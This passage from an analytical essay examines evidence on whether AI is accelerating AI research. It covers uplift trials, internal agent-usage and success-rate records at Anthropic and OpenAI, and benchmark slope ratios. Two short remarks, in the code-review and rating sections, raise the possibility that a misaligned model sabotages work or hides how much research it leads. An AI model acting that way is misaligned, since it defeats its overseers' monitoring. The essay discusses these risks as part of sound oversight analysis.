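If Kwa is right, a 4-fold uplift was already enough in April to double progress. If Anthropic's April estimate is right, even a 12-fold uplift is far too little, and either progress at the company has doubled for some other reason or the surveys greatly underestimate uplift. Better surveys alone can't settle this, but a reliable figure for uplift would remove one of the two unknowns.

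### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known check on such estimates is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose their tools, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

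It was important to define the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or people split a job into smaller parts. Becker and colleagues instead compared the time that similar jobs took from start to finish:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

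The researchers adjusted for the developers' own forecasts of how hard each task would be, which made the comparison less noisy. They estimated that AI increased the time developers took by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. Before the study, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%. Afterward, having worked both ways, they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

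The measured slowdown is out of date because models have improved greatly since then. The conditions also suited people unusually well, since the developers knew their large, mature projects intimately and those projects had strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, but they did not claim that AI would slow down developers elsewhere.

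The gap between felt and measured speed may have lasted longer. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI (100 ÷ 80) but were actually 0.84 times as fast (100 ÷ 119), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figures by the same factor would reduce 4 times to about 2.7 and 12 times to about 8. I wouldn't put much weight on those corrected numbers. People may have become better at judging their speed after another year and a half with these tools, or worse, because it is hard to keep track of time while several agents work in the background.

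### When developers refused to work without AI

METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI helped a little or not at all.

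But METR (2026) considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their tasks without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour rather than $150, probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

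Leaving out a few jobs on which AI saves the most time can hide most of its effect. For example, a developer might have nine jobs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If she leaves out the tenth, the total falls from 18 hours to 16.2, and AI appears to save only 10%.

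The remaining tasks had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI, and some developers wrote more tests or documentation when they could use AI. Those who used agents also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they did unrelated work while they waited. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but it can't say by how much. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so this kind of trial loses the participants it most needs as its results become more important.

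### Using an older model as the comparison

One solution is to compare a new model with an older one rather than with no AI at all, because people are more willing to use an older model than to work without AI. Experimenters may also be able to hide which model each person has, which is impossible when one group has none.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour results, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4). Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold the tasks that AI does best.

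The gain was measured on only one task, which had a clear score, so it could be much smaller for a researcher deciding what to investigate next. The count of active hours also leaves out time spent waiting for the agent, which matters if a team needs the result before it can continue.

A comparison with an older model also measures only the new model's extra uplift, so the total depends on how much the older model helped. If Opus 4.6 made researchers 1.3 times as productive, Fable 5 would make them about 2.3 times as productive (1.3 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as productive, as staff estimated on average, the total would be 4.5 times. Kwa's estimate of the uplift needed to double progress, 3.5 times, lies between these totals. A company could avoid some of this uncertainty by running such a comparison for every new model and multiplying the results, but it would have had to start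 when people were still willing to work without AI.

### What a trial inside a laboratory would cost

The experiment best suited to checking the thresholds would take place inside an AI company, using the company's own researchers, chips and unreleased models. The company can assign the work, so it wouldn't have to rely on volunteers. It could list real research tasks in advance, randomly choose whether researchers do each one with the newest model or an older one, and have colleagues judge the results without knowing which model was used.

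How many tasks would that take? Experimenters usually want a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With two equal groups, the number of tasks needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ (ln u)²

Here *u* is the speedup they want to be able to detect, and σ measures how much completion times vary for reasons unrelated to AI. The interval from METR's 2025 trial implies a σ of about 0.62, so a task commonly takes nearly twice as long as expected, or little more than half as long. The formula then becomes about 6 ÷ (ln *u*)².

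| Speedup from the newer model | Tasks needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | About 1,320 |
| 1.2 times | About 360 |
| 1.5 times | About 74 |
| 2 times | About 26 |

To detect a speedup of 1.5 times, the company would need about 37 tasks in each group. If a task takes two days with the new model and three with the old one, the trial would take about 37 extra days of researchers' time. That is very little for a large AI company, even if it has to double the number of tasks because several come from the same person. The extra time therefore seems a poor reason to rely on a Slack poll instead.

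However, a trial of separate tasks can't measure how much faster the whole company works. It misses any gain from choosing better projects, and any loss when two teams make the same discovery or wait for the same chips. To include these effects, the company would have to randomise whole teams and compare what they achieve over several months.

A trial that gave some teams the new model and others the older one would sacrifice far more research and be less precise. A company with 40 research teams could put only 20 in each group. If the teams' results varied as much as METR's task times, the trial could reliably detect only a speedup of about 1.7 times or more. If the new model made teams 1.8 times as productive, the 20 teams without it would do 44% less work than they could have with it. Over three months, the company would lose about as much work as if it had stopped all its research for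 three weeks. Teams also share code and results, so those with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the new one, and the trial would underestimate the speedup.

Companies could make these experiments less disruptive by using delays they already accept. After its 14-day wait, Anthropic could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams, and to the rest two or three weeks later. A few weeks would be too short to show whether models are improving faster, but long enough to show how much each team's work changes when it gets the new model. The company could repeat this with every model and combine the results, and no one would have to work without AI.

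## Records of how AI is used inside the laboratories

AI companies can also study the work their researchers already do with AI. This doesn't require them to invent tasks or have anyone work without AI. When a researcher gives an agent a job, the company can store the request, the code the agent wrote, the computing power it used and often the outcome. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

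Outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls these releases patchy and voluntary.

### The share of code that Claude writes

Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The same share of AI-written code can correspond to very different changes in output. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand. If Claude takes over 800 of those lines, its share is 80% and the team produces no more code than before. If the team still writes 1,000 lines by hand and Claude adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but total output has grown fivefold.

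Anthropic's code output grew about eightfold, by the figure Kwa used. If Claude writes 80% of that code and people write the rest, people now write 1.6 times as much by hand (20% of 8) as when they wrote nearly all of it, which seems unlikely. Claude's share may be closer to 90%, or the two figures may count code differently.

One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, is that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

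The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewing code used to take a quarter of an engineer's week, reviewing five times as much code with equal care would take 125% of it. The company would then have to let code wait, review it less carefully or have AI review it too. The last two options would keep research moving, but they could make it easier to miss sabotage by a misaligned model.

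Economists have found a similar gap between code and finished products in ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. A July study by He and colleagues (2026) also found that the amount of finished product increased less than the amount of code. Counting releases may understate the benefit if each release now contains more improvements, or if the extra code takes months to reach users. But the lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that these aren't the whole explanation.

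An AI company's closest equivalent to a software release is a change that makes the next model better. Counting those changes would be much more useful for judging the pace of progress than counting lines of code. Claude could write 99% of Anthropic's code while people still chose every experiment and waited just as long for chips. The pace of progress could also double with Claude writing only 50% of the code, if slow coding had been delaying the most important experiments.

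### Work that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of research by how much of the work Claude does. At the level called AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise it. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August.

This measure is closer to the threshold than a share of code is, because it covers research as a whole. If Claude took over 26% of the old workload, that work needed no human time, and nothing else changed, researchers would be about 1.35 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.74), a speedup of 35% rather than 26%. Supervision would make the gain smaller, but the gain could also be larger because Claude probably speeds up much of the other 74% without leading it.

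The share can also rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose researchers still carry out 74 projects, and Claude leads 26 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude then leads 26% of the projects, but the staff have as much work as before. How much this speeds up progress depends on whether the extra projects were worth doing.

To meet the part of Anthropic's threshold about replacing its research staff, Claude would have to be able to do all their work, including supervision. The August figure is decent evidence that people still led most of the work, but weaker evidence about what Claude could have done. A company may hold back a capable model for safety reasons, and researchers need time to learn what they can delegate.

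Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A lenient model could make the share too high, and if the company switched to a newer model partway through, the switch could explain some of the rise. Anthropic could check this by having one model rerate the February and August work and having staff rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. With a sample of 400 pieces of work, the staff's estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The staff ratings would also make it harder for a misaligned model to hide how much of the research it was leading.

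### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no minimum success rate, so an agent that completes one such task in five could qualify. People also still have to define the tasks, which is often the hard part.

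OpenAI supported the claim with records of how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If three agents each spend a workday on the same bug and one fixes it, they have used three workdays to produce one fix.

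Infobae reports that by October, each researcher's agents worked 5.7 workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Few people could closely follow 16 agents, so as use grows, researchers may check less of what each agent does.

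Spending also rose quickly. The August figures come from OpenAI and the later ones from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Daily spending on agents | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | More than $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI calculates these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs may be much lower. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. That is a large amount even compared with AI researchers' pay, which suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful. But researchers aren't spending their own money, and some may leave agents running even when they are unlikely to find anything.

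*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than labour. If a company published this share every year and listed spending on AI agents separately, outsiders could see how far it was shifting research from people to machines.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since January 2025, when the company began counting. But OpenAI also had much more computing power, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where they might be asking instead. This suggests that agents save time for support staff as well as for researchers.

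### How OpenAI estimates success

Success rates are more informative than hours or dollars because they measure what the agents achieve. OpenAI estimated in November that agents' success rate had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

For its September figures, OpenAI grouped researchers' requests by how long a person would probably have needed to complete them. An AI system then judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

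Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes sense but could change the result a great deal. It is easy to see whether a crashed run finishes after an agent restarts it, but when an agent explains why a small gain disappeared in a larger trial, the researcher may read the explanation and move on without anyone ever finding out whether it was right. Suppose the AI judge can decide only 60 of 100 cases and finds that agents succeeded in 46% of them, or about 28. The success rate for all 100 could then be anything from 28% to 68%, because the other 40 could all be failures or all be successes.

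The judge can also make mistakes. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. Suppose the judge passes 10% of failures and fails 10% of successes. A measured rise from 13% to 35% would then correspond to a true rise from about 4% to 31%. The judge's mistakes would make the earlier figure more than three times too high but barely affect the later one.

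Whether agents had help also matters. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they typed a one-line reminder or spent an hour correcting the agent. TechRadar describes the November figures as tasks completed without human intervention, which would be a much stronger result. If the 35% instead included successes with help, and half of those successes needed it, agents would have completed only about 17% of the longer tasks alone.

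The researchers also give agents different tasks from month to month, and OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the rise. The table shows how success varies by type of work. It combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and iXBT, and some of the broader categories may overlap with the narrower ones.

| Work handed to agents | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
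| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Suppose a researcher gives agents only two kinds of job, monitoring and work on code for running finished models. If a quarter of the jobs are monitoring, the overall success rate is 38.5%. If she learns what agents are good at and makes monitoring three quarters of the jobs, the rate rises to 65.5%, though the agents are no better than before. But if a better model encourages researchers to assign harder tasks, the success rate can understate the improvement. A company could separate changes in ability from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

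An agent that is good at many steps may still be far from doing a whole project. At these rates, if failures at each step are independent, an agent would launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the result without help about 16% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). A researcher who steps in when the launch fails can make much better use of the agent's monitoring and analysis.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours

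Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these records show forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real research. He calls the September data a revelation about how messy real work is. From the November data, he calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raises the figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give a figure of about 9 minutes for its agents.

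By contrast, he finds that estimates based on benchmarks suggest tasks about 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using skilled people who may not know the particular project. An expert who does could be up to ten times as fast, but even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of more than three times for OpenAI.

Naam also argues that the length of task models can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. This can be true even though success rates have at least doubled since March. The estimates below assume that success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, and that the tasks in OpenAI's two groups take three and six hours.

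| Estimated task length | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | About 55 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| At 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The agents became much better at long tasks but, on this rough calculation, hardly more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are the less certain of the two because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in OpenAI's two groups.

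The success rate that matters depends on how easily a researcher can spot a failure. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and the researcher needs 20 minutes to give instructions and check the result. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. On average she spends 117 minutes instead of 180, which makes her about 1.5 times as fast. If instructions and checking took more than 83 minutes, it would be faster to do the task herself from the start. An agent can therefore speed up research even if its success rate is far too low for it to replace the researcher.

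### Do the records fit a finding below High?

In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below its High threshold, which requires an impact like that of giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. It announced its AI research intern the same month. The two statements are consistent because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the two levels are close enough that the finding is worth comparing with records of how OpenAI uses AI internally.

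The success rates support OpenAI's assessment. Agents failed more than half of the half-day tasks, a rate that most research teams would not accept from an engineer for long, and people had to help with many of the longer tasks that agents did complete. Researchers also complained of poor-quality output, which they called "AI slop", according to Infobae. In a survey of 101 members of the research organisation, the median respondent would give up as much as 40% of the team for three months to keep the best agents. In a team of ten, the remaining six people's agents would have to make up for four lost colleagues. That is about two thirds of a colleague per person, less than the whole assistant per researcher that High requires.

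The threshold concerns impact, though, and an agent can have as much impact as a person without working like one. It can try the same task ten times, work overnight and answer questions within seconds. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a 2024 model. The poll question is very close to the wording of the High threshold, so the result suggests that the model has crossed it.

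OpenAI published the poll in November, a day after it found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, so the researchers may have been comparing the engineer with that model or a similar one. If so, the poll supports the November finding without undermining the September one. The September success rates run only to July, and they fit a model below High better than one above it. But they don't firmly rule out that the model had reached High, because OpenAI has never specified how much speed and low cost can make up for a less reliable assistant's mistakes.

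### Where researchers are still needed

OpenAI's researchers still supply most of the important ideas. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

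People may take too much credit for an idea that came up in conversation, or forget which of the agent's suggestions led to it. Still, their answers fit the success rates, which are high for monitoring and much lower for building things. Researchers also think they are better than the agent at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One told OpenAI he had no confidence that this advantage would last.

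Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research category, according to TechRadar. OpenAI attributes this to recruitment and to existing staff changing focus. Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, but hours of work alone are not enough to determine this. For example, if safety work grew by 77% while agents made capabilities research three times as productive, safety research could still be falling behind.

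### Progress without AI

Even complete records of what agents do would not show how fast a company would have improved without them. If agents had never existed, OpenAI might have hired more engineers, bought different chips or dropped its least promising projects.

Interruptions are imperfect natural experiments because people quickly find other things to do. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research environments in August, the computing power that certain training workloads used for Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so total use hardly changed. If a company's agents stopped working for a week, its researchers would probably also switch to reading, planning and other work they could do without agents. The immediate loss would be small, but the loss from a year without agents could be far larger.

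OpenAI attributes a steep acceleration in its pretraining results in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Usage records can't confirm this, because AI agents could have run for the same number of hours whether they caused most of the acceleration or very little of it.

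## Measuring whether AI capabilities are improving faster

Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which models improve, which can't be measured from records of agents' work. To test for a doubling, assessors have to score models from several years on a single scale, calculate how many points a year the company's models gain, and compare that rate with the rate in an earlier period. If the rate has risen, they also have to judge whether AI caused the increase.

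### One scale for models and benchmarks

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show whether AI capabilities are improving faster. Models from 2026 answer nearly every question correctly on benchmarks that were hard in 2023, and a model from 2023 would fail almost every question on the hardest benchmarks of 2026. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, therefore combines results from many benchmarks, with some models tested on more than one. If some models from 2024 were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with a model tested only on the new one.

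Epoch assumes that each model has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, k. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known results at once. The table shows the scores two imaginary models would get if k were 0.2 for every benchmark.

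| Benchmark difficulty | Model with capability 150 | Model with capability 155 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 98% | 99% |
| 140 | 88% | 95% |
| 150 | 50% | 73% |
| 160 | 12% | 27% |

The five extra points of capability add 23 percentage points on the benchmark with difficulty 150, but only 1 on the easiest. A few wrongly marked questions on an easy benchmark can therefore look like several points of capability. To place the newest models accurately, an index needs benchmarks that those models often fail, and these are becoming scarce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update on public models, warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

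Epoch set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Different scores would not change the ratio between one year's gain and another's. But comparing gains this way assumes that a point represents the same increase in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and nothing outside the formula guarantees this.

Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which covers models that outsiders can't see. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI scores correlate well with METR's time horizons, which would make sense if Anthropic's index relied heavily on agentic coding tasks. He used that correlation to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at about 40 hours. The longest task in METR's set would take a person 30 hours, so METR couldn't check this estimate and reported only that the horizon was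 at least 16 hours.

### Fitting a slope ratio

With the scores in hand, assessors plot them against time, choose a date as the breakpoint and fit a straight line to the models on each side of it. The slope ratio compares the two lines:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. That is about 1.1 times the usual rate since 2024, which Epoch puts at 14 to 15 points a year. It is twice the rate before the spring of 2024, when the best score rose by about 8 points a year. Whether the pace of progress appears to have doubled or hardly changed therefore depends on which earlier period is used for comparison.

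Most of that doubling happened in 2024, when AI agents contributed little to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Two trends fit those three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves also fit each measure well, so Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

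A new training method can thus raise the slope as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, even if AI didn't do the research. So it makes sense that Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest sustained rate it reached without significant help from AI. If that rate includes progress from the first reasoning models, the public data show almost no acceleration by September 2026.

### The slope in Anthropic's system cards

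Anthropic's slope figures looked most dramatic in April, when they were based on the least data. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, examines the slope with a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Progress rose from 15.7 points a year before the breakpoint to 67.4 after it, an increase of about 4.3 times.

The essay's author estimates from the chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, about three times the earlier rate, but the author suspects that the chart reading is slightly off. Small errors greatly affect a rate calculated over such a short period. If each model's true score could be 3 points higher or lower, the real gain could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points, and the rate could be about 0.8 to 5.4 times the earlier one.

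Later figures covered more time and more models. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7 times, according to Zvi. A sudden gain counts for less when assessors average it over most of a year, so the drop from 4.3 doesn't mean that progress slowed after April.

These ratios also don't show what caused a speedup. In August, Anthropic was still fairly confident that factors other than AI explained its 2025 speedup, but METR later found it plausible that the models in Anthropic's August Risk Report had already crossed the threshold.

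### Where the breakpoint falls

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration if the breakpoint comes just before it. Suppose a company's best model scores 140 in January 2025, 145 in July and 150 in January 2026. A new training method then raises the best score to 158 by April. After that, progress returns to the old pace, and the score reaches 163 in October. The table gives the ratio for three breakpoints, using only the first and last score on each side.

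| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 10 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| January 2026 | 10 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| April 2026 | 14.4 | 10 | 0.7 |

An assessor could report from the same five scores that progress had sped up by 70% or slowed by 30%, depending on where they put the breakpoint. Choosing it after looking at the chart makes this problem worse, because people tend to put it where the bend looks sharpest. A company could instead fix the date in advance, such as when its staff first said that AI made a real difference to their work. It could also publish the ratio for every reasonable date.

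Collecting data for longer helps to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. In this example, if the model kept gaining 10 points a year until October 2027, the ratio for the January breakpoint would fall from 1.7 to about 1.3. If the rate of improvement had really doubled, the ratio would stay near 2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had much more evidence than a public chart provides. It received AECI scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on those tasks. It also received historical data on the company's algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount, and on which staff it credited with which advances. Zvi's list of the material includes records of spending on agents and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

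The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met METR frequently and commented on its analysis. The roughly 15 interviews with key staff left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore relied largely on scores that Anthropic had measured.

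METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a simpler version of this comparison, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks over the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval includes a ratio of 2, but the ratio is more likely to be below 2. If each side of the interval is roughly half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AECI growth had at least doubled is about 40%.

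Based on all the evidence it saw, METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which allows for the scatter of scores around the two lines but not for the possibility that the index, the dates or the method is wrong. Lorica reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

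The METR team did not fully agree either, but most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They had at first thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, some other input to research would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

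### Anthropic alone or the whole industry

When METR included models from other companies, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose Anthropic's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, while the best score from any company used to rise by 13 and now rises by 18. Anthropic's ratio would be 1.9, but the industry's would be 1.4. A company that is catching up can copy ideas that others have shown to work, so its progress may slow once it takes the lead.

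METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 20% higher, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But Anthropic's threshold is based on its own fastest rate, so comparing it with other companies can't establish whether it has crossed the threshold. The comparison is more useful for judging what caused the acceleration, because competitors' ideas could explain it instead of AI.

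A figure of 1.4 for the industry is also hard to interpret, because METR had internal scores only for Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had equally strong unreleased models, the combined ratio would be too low.

### The part played by unreleased models

Much of the difference between the public record and METR's finding comes from models that Anthropic has not released. METR calls the recent ones Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. According to Infobae, these newer models account for the rise from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to METR's 1.9.

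The internal models matter even more for the shape of the trend. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The ratio would then fall over time, as in the example with the training method. The internal models are evidence against a single jump because they continued the steeper trend for several months afterward.

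Companies usually release a model some time after training it. If assessors date old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, they shorten the recent period and make recent progress look faster. With a three-month gap, twelve months of steady progress would appear to take nine, which gives a ratio of 1.3 without any acceleration. The calculation is sound only if assessors date every model the same way.

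The choice of models can also bias the measurement. Developers mostly did not release older models that disappointed them, and nobody outside each company knows how many there were. METR included one unreleased model from 2022, but a fair comparison needs either the best model from each period or all of them. A company could remove this doubt by recording the date and score of every large training run, whether or not it released the model.

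Three or four extra models are also a small sample. Suppose each score is typically about 3 points too high or too low, and the errors are independent. With six models spread evenly over a year, the estimated slope would typically be off by about 3.5 points a year, which is accurate enough to distinguish 15 points a year from 30. With three models spread over half a year, it would typically be off by about 8.5 points a year.

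Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single ratio for the year since October 2025 can't show that gains compound, because it can't show whether the acceleration is itself speeding up. Assessors would have to find that progress was faster in the second half of the year than in the first, and the benchmark scores are probably too few and too noisy for that. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and lists them among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

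### Ruling out training compute

Companies can make better models by spending more on computing power, so METR had to check whether this explained the faster progress. METR was confident that it did not, because the growth of training compute had not sped up. The figures behind this conclusion aren't public, but the example from Anthropic's policy illustrates the reasoning.

In that example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold scaleup. Progress at 1.9 times that pace means a scaleup of about 65-fold (9 raised to the power 1.9). If algorithms had improved as usual, training compute would have had to grow about 22-fold in a year instead of threefold, which anyone with the company's records would notice at once.

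If training compute only tripled, algorithms must have become about 22 times as efficient, which would normally take 2.8 years. Cotra reaches a similar figure and estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

Algorithms here include everything other than the amount of training compute, and AI is only one thing that could have improved them. Anthropic might have hired more researchers, run more experiments, bought better data or discovered a useful new method. Its computing power for experiments could have grown faster even if its computing power for the final training run did not.

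Agents can also score higher because they are allowed to work for longer. If Anthropic gave its newest models ten times the budget per task, AECI could rise without much improvement in the models themselves. METR had data on what agents spent on these tasks, so it could check for this, but readers of the public report can't.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration and tentatively put its share at about 80%. It thought other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If both judgements are right, AI's contribution grew during the year while the other causes weakened.

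AI can account for 80% of an increase in pace without having doubled the pace by itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18. Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

| Present pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI, if AI explains 80% of the rise | Present pace ÷ pace without AI |
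|---|---|---|
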